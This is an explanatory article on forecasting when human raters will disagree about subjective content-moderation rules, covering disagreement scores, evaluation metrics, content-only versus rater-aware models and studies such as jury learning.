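# Predicting When Human Raters Will Disagree About Subjective Content-Moderation Rules

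## What it means for raters to split on a rule, and how a forecast is scored

Content moderation means deciding which posts and comments may stay on an online platform. On Reddit, which hosts many thousands of discussion communities, volunteer moderators do much of this work, and each community's team applies its own rules. Some rules need little judgement. To enforce a ban on links, for example, a moderator only has to look for a link. A subjective rule, such as a ban on rudeness, takes more judgement, so careful people can read the same comment and reach opposite decisions, as moderators do on a noticeable minority of comments. Disagreement prediction means trying to tell in advance which comments will divide them. A "rater" is anyone who makes such judgements, whether a moderator, a paid crowdworker or an annotator who labels data for research, and the raters who judge the same item form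 a "panel".

In *Venire* (2024), Koshy, Choi and colleagues describe a tool that sends contentious comments to a panel. They asked moderators from several communities to act as newcomers to r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post opinions they are willing to have changed. Rule 2 of the forum is "Don't be rude or hostile to other users." A moderator from a fan fiction community hesitated over a comment that called another user a Marxist, because some people "wouldn't mind that affiliation" and others would take it as a plain insult.

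Both votes are easy to defend. The guidelines for Rule 2 treat criticism of an argument as more acceptable than criticism of a person, and "Marxist" describes the person. In an American political quarrel, it is often an accusation. But the word also names a position that many people hold openly, and the guidelines do not list political labels among the insults. The closest practice example, in which a commenter called another user's statements "pretty misogynistic", doesn't settle the question. The moderators let that comment stand because it criticized the statements and not their author. By that reasoning "Marxist" is worse, but unlike "misogynistic" it need not be a condemnation.

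### Why raters split

A 3–2 vote on the Marxist comment could have several causes. The raters may have different values, so that one finds political name-calling hostile and another finds it normal. The rule may be unclear, so that two raters agree the word is a little unfriendly but don't know how much unfriendliness the rule allows. The text may be ambiguous, because it can be read as a description or a taunt. The raters may be missing context, such as whether the other user had just said he was a Marxist, which would make the word harmless. Or a rater may have carelessly clicked the wrong button.

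These causes call for different responses. Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026), in *Data Annotation as Measurement*, recommend retraining raters who don't follow instructions, improving instructions that leave the answer open, and changing the data when the item itself is ambiguous. They describe managers who treated every item with low agreement as rater error and refused to pay for the work, which doesn't fix a vague instruction. Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *A Taxonomy of Rater Disagreements*, separate disagreement that would go away if raters had the missing context, more time or the relevant expertise from disagreement that would remain because raters hold different opinions. Not all of the remaining disagreement deserves respect. Their example is a sports fan who finds an insult toxic when it targets his own team but acceptable when it targets a rival.

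In *Why Don't You Do It Right?*, Sandri, Leonardelli and colleagues (2023) had a trained linguist identify the main cause of disagreement for each of 1,518 tweets on which five crowdworkers had split 3–2 over offensiveness. Differences in the raters' beliefs and sensitivities accounted for 996 tweets (66%), ambiguous wording for 302 (20%), missing information for 218 (14%) and carelessness for 2. These figures are uncertain because the linguist inferred differences in beliefs and sensitivities largely from the topic of the tweet, without asking the raters. A second linguist labelled 200 of the tweets and agreed with the first only moderately, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.59 (kappa corrects agreement for chance and reaches 1 when two people always agree). About 40% of the tweets had more than one cause. The scheme also has no category for an unclear rule, so any splits over what "offensive" means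 were probably counted as differences in beliefs and sensitivities.

The figure for carelessness needs caution because strict quality control had already kept poor workers out of that dataset. *Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026), a survey of research on disagreement, cites a finding that raters gave inconsistent answers around 25% of the time across four language tasks. Carelessness does not explain all of this inconsistency. Zhang and colleagues observe that the same person may go either way on a borderline comment, and that people change their minds over the years. Asking the same rater twice would help to separate wavering from settled differences between people, but few papers report this check. Harvey and colleagues cite a count of 56 out of more than 80,000 papers in the main archive of computational linguistics.

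*Not All Subjectivity Is the Same!* (2026) illustrates missing context with reclaimed slurs, which their former targets now use among themselves. Whether such a slur counts as hate speech depends on who is speaking, and that may not be clear from the words alone. Context does not resolve every split, however. In *ToxiREX*, Schouten, Markov and Vossen (2026) showed Reddit comments in their threads to native speakers and found that apparent disagreements often came from defensible alternative readings.

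*Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (Ni, Fan and colleagues, 2025) cites several earlier analyses which found that most disagreement had systematic causes, such as ambiguity and sensitivity to context. Splits with these causes are easier to forecast than splits caused by carelessness, since a misclick leaves no trace in the comment. A model can find an ambiguous phrase in the text, but it has less evidence of a difference in values, because the comment shows the topic but not what the raters believe about it.

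### Turning votes into a number

Suppose that a share *p* of all the raters who might judge a comment would vote "violation", and pick two of them at random. Both vote "violation" with probability *p*², and neither does with probability (1 − *p*)². They therefore differ with probability

1 − *p*² − (1 − *p*)² = 2*p*(1 − *p*).

This is the disagreement score. It is 0 when all raters agree, 0.32 when *p* is 0.8 or 0.2, and 0.5, its maximum, when they split evenly. *Direct Uncertainty Prediction for Medical Second Opinions* (Raghu, Blumer and colleagues, 2019) applies the general form, 1 minus the sum of the squared shares, to doctors' grades of an eye disease on a five-point scale.

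Another common measure is the variance of the votes, *p*(1 − *p*), which peaks at 0.25. For yes/no votes it is half the disagreement score, so both measures rank comments in the same order. The measures differ on graded scales, where the variance gives more weight to a gap between grades 1 and 5 than to a gap between 1 and 2.

Nobody observes *p* directly. What researchers have is a panel of *n* raters, of whom *k* vote to remove. Each of the *k* disagrees with each of the other *n* − *k*, and the panel contains *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, so the share of pairs that disagree is

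2*k*(*n* − *k*) / (*n*(*n* − 1)).

A panel of five has ten pairs. A 5–0 vote has no disagreeing pairs, a 4–1 vote has four (0.4) and a 3–2 vote has six (0.6). The last figure exceeds the disagreement score's maximum of 0.5 because a small panel can be more evenly divided than chance would usually make it. If raters vote independently, the share of disagreeing pairs averages 2*p*(1 − *p*) over many panels. Substituting *k*/*n* for *p* in that formula gives 0.48 for a 3–2 vote, and on average this shortcut is a fifth too low for panels of five. Anyone comparing scores across papers should check which version each one uses.

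Many studies sort items into two groups instead of measuring the degree of disagreement. An item is low-consensus if its panel's split reaches a set threshold, which varies between studies. Koshy and colleagues count a 3–2 vote as low-consensus on panels of five, and a 4–2 or 3–3 vote on panels of six. *Everyone's Voice Matters* (Wan, Kim and Kang, 2023) counts any dissent as disagreement in its yes/no measure, so a 4–1 vote qualifies there but not under Koshy and colleagues' threshold. The choice of threshold changes the base rate, which is the share of items in a dataset that are low-consensus, and therefore the difficulty of the forecasting task.

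### Scoring a forecast

The table below lists ten invented comments, each judged by five raters. A comment counts as low-consensus if the vote was 3–2 either way. A model forecasts the share of raters who will vote to remove each comment, and flags the comment as likely low-consensus when the forecast variance is above 0.20.

| Comment | Votes to remove | Actual variance | Forecast share | Forecast variance | Flagged | Low-consensus |
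|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 of 5 | 0.24 | 0.5 | 0.25 | yes | yes |
| 2 | 2 of 5 | 0.24 | 0.3 | 0.21 | yes | yes |
| 3 | 3 of 5 | 0.24 | 0.9 | 0.09 | no | yes |
| 4 | 4 of 5 | 0.16 | 0.6 | 0.24 | yes | no |
| 5 | 0 of 5 | 0.00 | 0.4 | 0.24 | yes | no |
| 6 | 1 of 5 | 0.16 | 0.2 | 0.16 | no | no |
| 7 | 5 of 5 | 0.00 | 0.8 | 0.16 | no | no |
| 8 | 5 of 5 | 0.00 | 1.0 | 0.00 | no | no |
| 9 | 0 of 5 | 0.00 | 0.0 | 0.00 | no | no |
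| 10 | 0 of 5 | 0.00 | 0.0 | 0.00 | no | no |

Accuracy is the share of comments that the model sorts correctly. Here it is 7 out of 10: the model rightly flags comments 1 and 2 and rightly leaves comments 6 to 10 alone. That sounds respectable, but a model that never flags anything would also get 7 out of 10, because the base rate is 0.3. An accuracy figure means little without the base rate next to it. (Under the any-dissent limit, the same ten panels would have a base rate of 0.5.)

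Precision is the share of flags that are correct, here 2 out of 4, or 0.5. Random flagging would give a precision of 0.3 on average. Recall is the share of low-consensus cases that the model flags, here 2 out of 3, or 0.67. The model that never flags has a recall of zero. Raising one of these measures usually lowers the other. With a threshold of 0.05, the model flags comments 1 to 7, which raises recall to 1 but lowers precision to 3 out of 7 and accuracy to 6 out of 10.

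AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) does not require a threshold. It is the probability that the model ranks a random low-consensus case above a random high-consensus one, and 0.5 is chance. Three low-consensus and seven high-consensus comments make 21 pairs. Comment 1 outranks all seven high-consensus comments, comment 2 outranks five and comment 3 outranks three, so the AUROC is 15/21, or 0.71. Because AUROC does not depend on the base rate, it is useful for comparing datasets, but a moderation team cannot use it to determine how many of its flags will be false alarms.

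Xu and Jurgens object that accuracy, precision and recall assume a single correct label, which a subjective task may not have. This objection is stronger against a model that predicts the verdict than against one that predicts whether a panel will split, because whether a panel split has a definite answer. The yes/no measures do ignore the degree of disagreement, so comments 6 and 7 count the same although one panel had a dissenter and the other had none.

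The correlation between forecast and actual variance reflects degrees of disagreement. It runs from −1 to 1, and for the ten comments it is 0.52. Ni and colleagues use this measure and acknowledge its limits. If the true shares for two comments are 0.4 and 0.5 and the model forecasts 0.1 and 0.2, the correlation is perfect although the model badly underestimates both splits. A forecast of 0.8 when the true share is 0.2 also has the right variance, even though it predicts the wrong verdict. They therefore also report the average gap between forecast and actual shares, which is 0.13 in the table. This gap can't replace the correlation, because a forecast can have a smaller gap and still rank comments incorrectly. If the true shares are 0.33 and 0.4, forecasts of 0.4 and 0.33 are closer on average than forecasts of 0.15 and 0.4, but they rank the wrong comment as more contentious.

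### Two meanings of "rater-blind"

A rater-blind prediction is a forecast of a split made without information about which raters will judge the item. Two quite different kinds of model fit this definition.

A content-only model uses no information about individual raters. Raghu and colleagues train theirs on photographs of the retina, and Wan and colleagues train one version of theirs on text. Both models learn to output a measure of disagreement itself, a method called direct disagreement prediction. This method needs training items with several votes each, because a single vote can't show disagreement.

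A rater-averaged model uses information about individual raters, but not about the ones on the panel. Koshy and colleagues give their model a comment and the identity of one rater, and it predicts that rater's vote. For a rater-blind forecast, they repeat this for a random sample of 100 raters from the training data and compute the disagreement score of the 100 predicted votes. If 70 of those votes are for removal, the score is about 0.42. For a rater-aware forecast, they run the same model on the raters who judged the comment. This approach can learn from singly labelled data, where each item has one rater's decision, as in most moderation logs.

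If the rater-averaged method rounds each prediction to yes or no, it captures differences between raters but misses hesitation they all share. Suppose each of 100 raters has a 60% chance of voting to remove a comment. The model will forecast 100 votes for removal and a disagreement score of zero, although two raters would differ 48% of the time. A content-only model could in principle learn both sources of disagreement from past votes, but it cannot adjust when the panel changes.

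Researchers have pursued four views of what a good forecast needs. The first is that the content is enough, because some text will divide almost any panel and a model can learn to recognise it. The second is that the forecast also depends on knowing the raters, since the same comment may split one panel but not another. The third is that a language model can simulate the panel's votes, because it has been trained on enough human writing to estimate how people would vote. The fourth is that raters can predict disagreement themselves, since a moderator who hesitates over "Marxist" may well suspect that colleagues would hesitate too.

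## The view that the content alone shows where raters will split

Even disagreement rooted in raters' values may be partly predictable from the text. As a forum's moderators change, they will keep disagreeing about comments that call someone a "Marxist" as long as they differ over political name-calling. A model can learn this from past votes without knowing who holds which opinion.

A platform using this approach can also score a comment as soon as it arrives, before anyone has decided who will judge it, and need not record how each moderator votes. Villate-Castillo, Del Ser and Sanz (2024), in *A Collaborative Content Moderation Framework for Toxicity Detection*, list the difficulties of the alternatives: personal data about raters is often sensitive or unavailable, each rater usually supplies few labels, and models of individual raters scale badly to thousands of people. But because the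 approach leaves the raters out, its forecast describes an average panel from the pool that supplied the training votes, and goes out of date if a forum recruits much stricter moderators.

### Two ways to build the forecast

In direct disagreement prediction, the researcher turns the votes on each training item into a disagreement score and trains a model to predict that score from the content.

The more obvious method is to train an ordinary classifier to predict the votes and then calculate the disagreement from its output. A 70% probability of removal, for instance, gives a disagreement score of 0.42. This is convenient because many platforms already have such a classifier. But a 70% probability may not reflect disagreement, with three moderators in ten voting to keep the comment, because the classifier may also output 70% when the moderators would all agree but it can't predict which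 way they would vote.

### Why the classifier overstates disagreement

Raghu and colleagues prove that the second method is biased whenever raters have relevant information that the model lacks. Their doctors could know a patient's medical history and symptoms, while the model had only a photograph of the retina. Moderators often have the same advantage, since they can read the whole thread while a model may receive only the comment.

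Suppose that in half of the threads where someone replies "Marxist" to another user, that user has just described himself as one, and 10% of moderators would remove the comment. In the other half he has not, and 90% would remove it. Moderators mostly agree in both cases, so the disagreement score is 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18 in each. A classifier that receives only the comment can do no better than predict *p* = 0.5, which the formula converts to a disagreement score of 0.5, the maximum. A direct model trained on many such comments predicts 0.18, the average of the scores in its training data.

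The general argument is short. Let *O* be everything the raters see, *X* the part of it that the model receives, and *p*(*O*) the share of raters who would vote for removal. Write *U*(*p*) for 2*p*(1 − *p*). With unlimited training data, the two methods arrive at

direct prediction: E[*U*(*p*(*O*)) | *X*]

classifier: *U*(E[*p*(*O*) | *X*]).

The direct model averages the disagreement scores over everything that might be hidden, while the classifier averages the votes first and then computes the score. By the law of total expectation, the average of the direct forecasts over all items equals the average of the true scores, so direct prediction has no bias. The classifier's bias follows from Jensen's inequality. Because *U* is concave, meaning its graph bends downwards, *U* of an average is at least as large as the average of *U*. On average, the classifier therefore never underestimates disagreement,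 and it overestimates it whenever the hidden information would change *p*.

The size of the error also has a simple form. If *m* is the average of *p* given *X*, the gap between the two forecasts is

2*m*(1 − *m*) − E[2*p*(1 − *p*)] = 2(E[*p*²] − *m*²) = 2 Var(*p*).

Raghu and colleagues give the bias for any number of categories as the sum of the variances of each category's probability. With two categories, "remove" and "keep", the variances are equal. In the example, *p* is always 0.4 away from its average of 0.5, so each variance is 0.16 and the sum is 0.32, which matches the gap between 0.5 and 0.18.

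The overestimate matters even to a team that only wants to rank comments, because its size varies from comment to comment. For example, 30% of moderators might remove a second comment whatever the rest of the thread contains. Its true score is 0.42, so it is more contentious than the "Marxist" comment. The direct model ranks the two correctly, but the classifier scores the second comment 0.42 and the "Marxist" comment 0.5, which reverses the order.

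If the model receives everything the raters see, the variance is zero and the theorem gives no reason to prefer either method. This matters for toxicity data because few toxicity datasets were labeled by raters who could see the earlier comments in a thread.

### Tests on images

Raghu and colleagues tested the method on retinal photographs that doctors had graded for diabetic eye disease. Most images had between one and three grades, and on more than 20% of them the doctors disagreed about whether the patient needed a referral. Training a model to predict the raw disagreement score worked poorly, so the researchers split the images into high and low disagreement at a score of 0.3. With three or fewer grades, any disagreement puts an image in the high group.

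The best direct model reached an AUROC of 78.1%, against 73.4% for a basic classifier and 76.6% for a strengthened one. The strengthened classifier is the fairer comparison because Raghu and colleagues trained its final layers, like the direct model's, only on images with several grades. They also corrected its overconfidence. These changes account for 3.2 points of the improvement over the basic classifier, and direct prediction adds another 1.5.

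A second test used a small set of images. Each typically had more than ten grades from specialists, plus a consensus grade that three doctors had reached by discussion. Every direct model beat every classifier at predicting where the majority grade would differ from the consensus. The best direct model scored 81.0% and the best classifier 79.0%. This task is slightly different from predicting disagreement among graders, since graders can agree with each other and still be wrong.

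The theorem may not be the whole explanation for these gains. In another experiment, Raghu and colleagues blurred ordinary images and generated three artificial labels for each, with more errors for blurrier images. Nothing was hidden from the model, yet direct prediction still had the higher AUROC, at 88.0% against 75.8% on one image collection and 85.3% against 79.1% on another. The two kinds of model appeared to rely on different features of the images. Perhaps a model trained to name the object learns less about blur than a model trained only to predict disagreement.

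The idea of predicting disagreement directly is older than the theorem. *CrowdVerge* (Gurari and Grauman, 2017) applied it to questions about photographs. Ten crowdworkers had answered each question, and at least nine answers had to match for the question to count as agreed. About half the questions met that threshold. The best model used the number of prominent objects in the picture, the length of the question and its first two words. It predicted agreement on questions beginning "what room" and disagreement on those beginning "why".

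On 121,512 test questions, this model's average precision (precision averaged over all levels of recall) was 27 percentage points above random guessing and 12 above a method that used a question-answering algorithm's confidence in its own answer. Some of the 12 points came from better features, since a neural network with much the same design as the question-answering algorithm, but trained to predict disagreement, scored about 9 points above the confidence-based method.

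CrowdVerge is weaker evidence for moderation than these gains suggest. Gurari and Grauman matched answers word for word, so two crowdworkers who used different words for the same thing counted as disagreeing. The model could therefore score well by recognising questions that allow many wordings. Its average precision was lowest on yes/no questions, the type closest to a moderation vote. Part of that shortfall arises because average precision rises with the share of questions that cause disagreement. Crowdworkers disagreed on only 26% of yes/no questions, compared with 65% of questions that called for neither a yes/no answer nor a number.

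### Forecasts for toxic comments

Villate-Castillo and colleagues applied direct prediction of disagreement to moderation. They used news-site comments from the Civil Comments platform and kept only those with at least ten raters, roughly 390,000 out of 2 million. DistilBERT, a small pretrained language model, uses each comment to predict whether the majority would call it toxic and how much the raters would disagree. They measured disagreement as twice the share of raters in the minority, so it runs from 0 for a unanimous panel to 1 for an even split.

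They then add conformal prediction, which sets error margins for a model's output by checking the model on comments held back from training. If 90% of the disagreement forecasts for those comments fall within 0.32 of the true value, a margin of 0.32 on either side should also cover the true value for about 90% of new comments, provided they resemble the held-back ones. For the toxicity verdict, the method returns a set of plausible labels instead of a margin. A comment goes to a human moderator if this set contains both "toxic" and "not toxic", or if the top of the disagreement range exceeds a limit the moderator has chosen.

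Learning the two tasks together helped only a little. The F1 score for toxicity, which combines precision and recall, rose from 71.6 to 72.5 at best. The average error of the disagreement forecast fell from 0.169 to 0.166 in the most accurate version. That error isn't impressive, since most comments had disagreement values between 0.4 and 0.8, and always guessing 0.6 would be off by at most 0.2 on those comments.

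In the 2024 version of the framework, the most accurate model's ranges were also wide, at about 0.63 on a scale from 0 to 1. A forecast of 0.5 therefore comes with a range from 0.18 to 0.82, which means the minority could be anywhere from 9% to 41% of the raters, and a moderator would treat those two splits very differently.

With the limit set to catch 85% of the contentious comments, the framework also flagged about 56% of the others. Suppose 300 of 1,000 comments are contentious. The framework would catch 255 of them and raise 392 false alarms, so about 39% of its flags would be correct, compared with 30% for random flagging. The framework would probably do worse on a live platform, because requiring ten raters had raised the share of toxic comments from 8% to 39%, and an ordinary stream of comments is likely to contain fewer contentious ones.

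One variant looked much better, catching 95% of the contentious comments and wrongly flagging 43% of the others, but its ranges contained the true value only 79% of the time instead of the intended 90%. Its flags also had a correlation of only 0.20 with actual disagreement, against about 0.46 for the other variants, which is hard to reconcile with its catching more contentious comments and raising fewer false alarms.

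The toxicity classifier's uncertainty was a usable but limited signal of rater disagreement. It flagged at most about 45% of contentious comments and wrongly flagged 24% to 28% of the rest. Lai, Urbinati and colleagues (2026) likewise found in *The Ghost Annotator* that language models' uncertainty rose with rater disagreement on four moderation datasets.

In a more recent comparison, *Quantifying and Predicting Disagreement in Graded Human Ratings*, Zhang and Çöltekin (2026) gave the same text features to models that predicted the variance of the ratings directly and to models that first predicted the full distribution of ratings. The results cast doubt on whether direct prediction ranks comments any better. The table shows how well each forecast ranked comments by their actual variance, where 1 is a perfect ranking. The yes/no classifier learned only what share of raters chose the upper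 part of the scale.

| Dataset | Average ratings per item | Direct | Best full-spread model | Yes/no classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive language | 4 | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.34 |
| Hate speech | 11 | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.44 |
| Toxicity | about 5 | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.29 |

Direct prediction estimated the amount of disagreement slightly better, with the lowest or joint lowest squared error on all three datasets, but it did not rank comments better. The theorem implies roughly this result if the raters saw little beyond the text. The advantage might return for moderators who read whole threads, but none of these experiments tested that.

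All the models did badly on the most polarised comments. Zhang and Çöltekin measured polarisation on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 means that half the raters chose the low end and half the high end. When the true value was close to 1, the forecasts stayed around 0.4. Some of this shortfall is justified, because a small panel can be perfectly divided by chance, and a good forecaster wouldn't expect that to happen again. But Zhang and Çöltekin suspect that raters' ideology and personal experience drive some of these splits, and the comment's text doesn't contain either.

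General signs that a text is difficult don't help much in predicting disagreement. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) tested whether human disagreement was related to six features of the text, including rare vocabulary and surface errors such as typos. Only length had a statistically significant effect, with people disagreeing more on longer texts. The paper conjectures that disagreement depends on where a text falls relative to the line each task draws between its categories. If so, a content-only model has to learn the boundary of each rule from votes on that rule.

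### The need for several votes per item

The main obstacle is getting those votes, because most moderation logs record only one decision per comment. Villate-Castillo and colleagues had to discard four fifths of their comments so that each remaining one had ten raters, and they cite advice to use at least 12 to 15. They acknowledge that the cost of extra raters limits their approach.

Training requires less than that advice suggests. Two raters per comment are enough, because the share of disagreeing pairs is correct on average for panels of any size. A single pair provides very little information about its own comment, but a model trained on thousands of pairs can average over similar comments and learn the right value. Large panels matter more for testing, when a researcher needs to know whether a particular comment was contentious.

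A moderation team could measure disagreement by giving a random sample of comments to a second moderator who doesn't know the first decision. Second decisions already in a log may be misleading, because many probably come from appeals, where the comments are unusually contentious and the second moderator knows the first decision.

The retinal experiments are somewhat reassuring about the size of such a sample, because performance stayed roughly constant once Raghu and colleagues used at least 30% of their images with several grades. Images with only one grade also helped. In the variance version of the task, a model trained end to end on images with several grades reached an AUROC of 72.9%, and reusing features from a classifier that had also learned from images with one grade raised this to 74.4%. A moderation team could similarly train a removal classifier on the full log, then train a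 small disagreement model on its features.

But single decisions can't fully replace the second votes. In the "Marxist" example, half of the logged decisions would be removals. The log would look the same if the thread made no difference and every such comment split the moderators evenly. The true disagreement score is 0.18 in the first case and 0.5 in the second, and no model can distinguish the two cases using only the comments and single decisions.

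## The view that a forecast must know who the raters are

A model that sees only a comment's text makes the same forecast no matter who will judge the comment. Suppose half of a forum's moderators remove almost every comment that calls someone a "Marxist" and the other half keep almost all of them. A panel drawn from one half will nearly always agree, while a mixed panel will usually split. Because the text is the same in both cases, a model needs information about the raters to predict which panel will split.

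Predictions of the average rating are also less accurate for some groups of raters than for others. In *Jury Learning*, Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022) trained an ordinary classifier on toxicity ratings from 0 to 4. Its predictions were off by an average of 0.83 points for Asian raters and 1.12 for Black raters. Modeling each rater individually reduced these errors to 0.62 and 0.65.

As Koshy and colleagues point out, models of individuals can also learn from data with only one label per comment. The moderators' names supply some of the information missing from single decisions. If half the logged decisions on "Marxist" comments are removals, the names may show that some moderators remove nearly all of them and others almost none, so two random moderators will often disagree. But if every moderator removes about half, the names don't help, because the moderators could be either inconsistent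 or responding to differences between threads.

### Learning each rater's habits

Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran (2021), in *Dealing with Disagreements*, built a model with one output per rater. A pretrained language model, shared across raters, turns each post into 768 numbers that represent its content. A small separate layer for each rater then turns those numbers into the probability that the rater would call the post hateful. Each label adjusts only the shared model and the layer of the rater who gave it. The shared model can therefore learn about language from everyone's labels, and each small layer only has to learn how one person judges.

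Davani and colleagues tested the design on 27,665 posts from the social network Gab, which 18 raters had labelled for hate speech, with about three raters per post. The variance of the 18 predicted votes tracked actual disagreement better than two standard measures of an ordinary classifier's uncertainty. A similar model trained to predict disagreement directly reached about the same correlation, 0.47.

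This doesn't show that rater identities are useless, because the forecast was averaged over raters. The variance covered all 18 raters, not just the three who had labelled the post.

Separate layers need many labels from each rater. The Gab raters had labelled about 4,800 posts each. In a second dataset, on emotions in Reddit posts, 29 of the 82 raters had supplied fewer than 1,000 training labels. Some had never marked a given emotion as present, so their layers had no positive examples of that emotion to learn from. The individual model did better than an ordinary classifier on only two of six emotions. Without the less active raters, it did better on four, though the margins were small.

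Training thousands of separate layers would also take a lot of computation. Davani and colleagues suggested grouping raters who tend to agree, and *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) found that models of these groups outperformed both majority-vote models and models of individual raters, while needing less computation than the individual models. In *iLab at SemEval-2023 Task 11 Le-Wi-Di*, Vitsakis, Parekh and colleagues (2023) found that their version of the one-output-per-rater design did poorly on datasets where raters held distinct opinions, which is where it should be most useful.

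Gordon and colleagues borrowed their design from recommender systems, which predict how a viewer will rate a film from that viewer's past ratings. Each rater has a vector of 32 numbers, which start out random and which training adjusts to help predict that rater's labels. Other vectors represent groups defined by traits such as gender, race and political affiliation. A neural network combines these vectors with a representation of the comment and predicts the rating.

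Raters with similar habits tend to get similar vectors, so the model can fill gaps in one rater's record from the records of others. This matters in the dataset that Gordon and colleagues used, where 17,280 raters judged 107,620 comments and most judged only about 20. They warn that a model can rely too heavily on other raters' records and erase the views of unusual raters about whom it has little data.

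### From individual predictions to a split

Suppose a model has produced the following invented predictions for the "Marxist" comment. Moderators A, B and C sit on both panels.

| Moderator | Predicted chance of removal | Panel 1 | Panel 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | yes | yes |
| B | 0.8 | yes | yes |
| C | 0.7 | yes | yes |
| D | 0.2 | yes | no |
| E | 0.1 | yes | no |
| F | 0.8 | no | yes |
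| G | 0.9 | no | yes |

Rounding each probability to a vote gives 3–2 for removal on panel 1 and 5–0 on panel 2. Keeping the probabilities preserves the moderators' hesitation. Two raters whose chances of voting for removal are *p*ᵢ and *p*ⱼ differ with probability

*p*ᵢ(1 − *p*ⱼ) + *p*ⱼ(1 − *p*ᵢ).

For A and D this is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74. The disagreement score, averaged over the ten pairs, is 0.55 for panel 1 and 0.30 for panel 2. The chance of a 3–2 vote in either direction is 78% on panel 1 and 22% on panel 2.

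The calculation assumes that the votes on a given comment are independent, which is often false. When the moderators are all influenced by a thread that the model doesn't receive, the formula overstates the probability that two raters differ. The error is 2 Cov(*p*ᵢ, *p*ⱼ), twice the covariance of their removal probabilities across threads. Adding rater identities therefore does not remove the bias that Raghu and colleagues proved for ordinary classifiers.

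The advantage over a forecast that ignores who the raters are also depends on knowing the panel in advance. If any moderator may take part, as in Koshy and colleagues' design, the forecast has to average over the whole team.

### Choosing a jury

Jury learning lets its user decide whose judgement counts by specifying the make-up of a jury, usually of 12, such as six women and six men. The software fills the seats at random with matching raters from the dataset, predicts each one's rating of the comment and averages the 12. It repeats this for 100 juries and returns the median of their averages. Because the jurors are individual raters, the predicted ratings of two women on the same jury can differ.

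The predictions were fairly accurate for actual groups of raters. On 550 comments that ten people had rated, the average predicted rating was off by 0.27 points. The ordinary classifier's error on average ratings was 0.41.

Gordon and colleagues recruited 18 moderators from Discord and Reddit to see what juries people would choose, and analysed the juries that 16 of them chose. The share of non-White members on these juries was 2.9 times the share among the dataset's raters. On average, the juries changed 13.6% of the ordinary classifier's toxicity decisions. The changed decisions tended to be on divisive comments, where two random raters disagreed 46.4% of the time, compared with 37.2% on the rest.

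Some of the 13.6% may come from the change of model rather than the choice of jurors. Gordon and colleagues compared the juries with a separate classifier, not with jury learning's own verdict for a jury that mirrors the dataset, and two different models will disagree on some borderline comments whoever sits on the jury. The figure also measures only changes in verdict. A new jury might turn a 7–5 vote into a 5–7 vote, which reverses the decision but leaves the amount of disagreement unchanged.

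### Asking what the targeted group would think

Fleisig, Abebe and Klein (2023), in *When the Majority is Wrong*, argue that members of a group are usually the best judges of whether a comment demeans that group. They may be a small minority of the raters, so a majority vote can easily override their view.

Their system uses a language model to name the group or groups a comment targets. A separate model predicts a rater's rating from the comment and a short description of the rater, covering demographics and answers to a survey about online experiences. The system then looks for raters whose descriptions match the targeted group and predicts their ratings. On 100 comments that Fleisig and colleagues checked by hand, the language model named exactly the right groups 58% of the time and at least some of them 81% of the time.

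The paper's main gains come from the rating model alone, tested on all raters, so they do not depend on identifying the target. Adding demographics and survey answers cut the model's average error on individual ratings by 22%, from 0.88 to 0.69, and its error on the variance among raters by 33%, from 1.16 to 0.78. The improvements were smaller for members of the targeted group, at 18% and 28%.

The baseline in each case is a text-only model trained on average ratings. That is a reasonable benchmark for individual ratings but a weak one for variance, since a model that gives every rater of a comment the same rating apparently predicts no variance at all. A content-only model trained to predict the variance itself would be harder to beat, and Fleisig and colleagues didn't test one. (Wan and colleagues did train a model to predict disagreement directly, with and without demographics.)

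### Demographics, survey answers or past judgements

Fleisig and colleagues used the same toxicity dataset as Gordon and colleagues but came to the opposite conclusion about rater identities. The table shows the average error on individual ratings.

| Information about the rater | Gordon and colleagues | Fleisig and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| Demographics | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| Identity | not tested | 0.92 |
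| Demographics and identity | 0.61 | 0.85 |
| Demographics and survey answers | not tested | 0.69 |

Adding raters' identities to their demographics cut the error by a quarter in Gordon and colleagues' study but increased it in Fleisig and colleagues' study. Fleisig and colleagues suspect the increase came from how they supplied the identity. They inserted an ID into the text, and a language model can use meaningful words better than an arbitrary label. Gordon and colleagues instead learned a vector for each rater.

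The figures in the first column are weaker evidence about demographics than they seem, because Gordon and colleagues never tested identity without demographics, as Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (2023) observed in *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*. Koshy and colleagues cite the figures as evidence that demographics add little.

Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues ran the missing comparison on part of the same dataset, with a different model. They took Davani and colleagues' design, with a separate output for each of 5,002 raters, and added layers shared by everyone of the same gender, age group, education or sexual orientation. The added layers brought no significant improvement, and layers for randomly shuffled groups did just as well. The paper's title refers to the ecological fallacy, the mistake of assuming that what is true of a group on average is true of each member. A forecast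 based on this assumption stereotypes the moderators and will often be wrong about them.

The result leaves open whether demographics help when no past judgements are available. *Beyond Demographics* (Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues, 2025) tested this by fine-tuning Llama 3, a large language model, on five datasets that included ratings of offensiveness and of the safety of AI conversations. The model received either the text alone or the text with the rater's ID, demographics (age, gender, race and education) or both.

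When the training data included other ratings by the same people, demographics improved the predictions and IDs improved them much more. Using both was no better than using IDs alone. When all the test raters were new, nothing did noticeably better than the text alone.

If the model had learned how older women tend to rate, for example, it should have been able to apply that to new raters. Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues suspected that the model had instead been using demographic profiles to identify individual raters. They compared raters with a unique combination of traits to raters who shared a common one, and found the large gains only among those with unique profiles.

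This casts doubt on Fleisig and colleagues' conclusion that a model can do without rater IDs, which would protect raters' privacy. In their dataset, fewer than 9% of the distinct combinations of demographic and survey answers belonged to more than one rater. If the same raters appeared in training and testing, the model could have used these combinations to identify individual raters. Combinations that single out one person also do little to protect that person's privacy.

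*Beyond Demographics* also complicates the explanation for why IDs failed in Fleisig and colleagues' experiment, because its models received IDs as text too, and the IDs worked. This may be because it used a much larger language model or had more data per rater, averaging about 56 ratings compared with 20 in Fleisig and colleagues' experiment.

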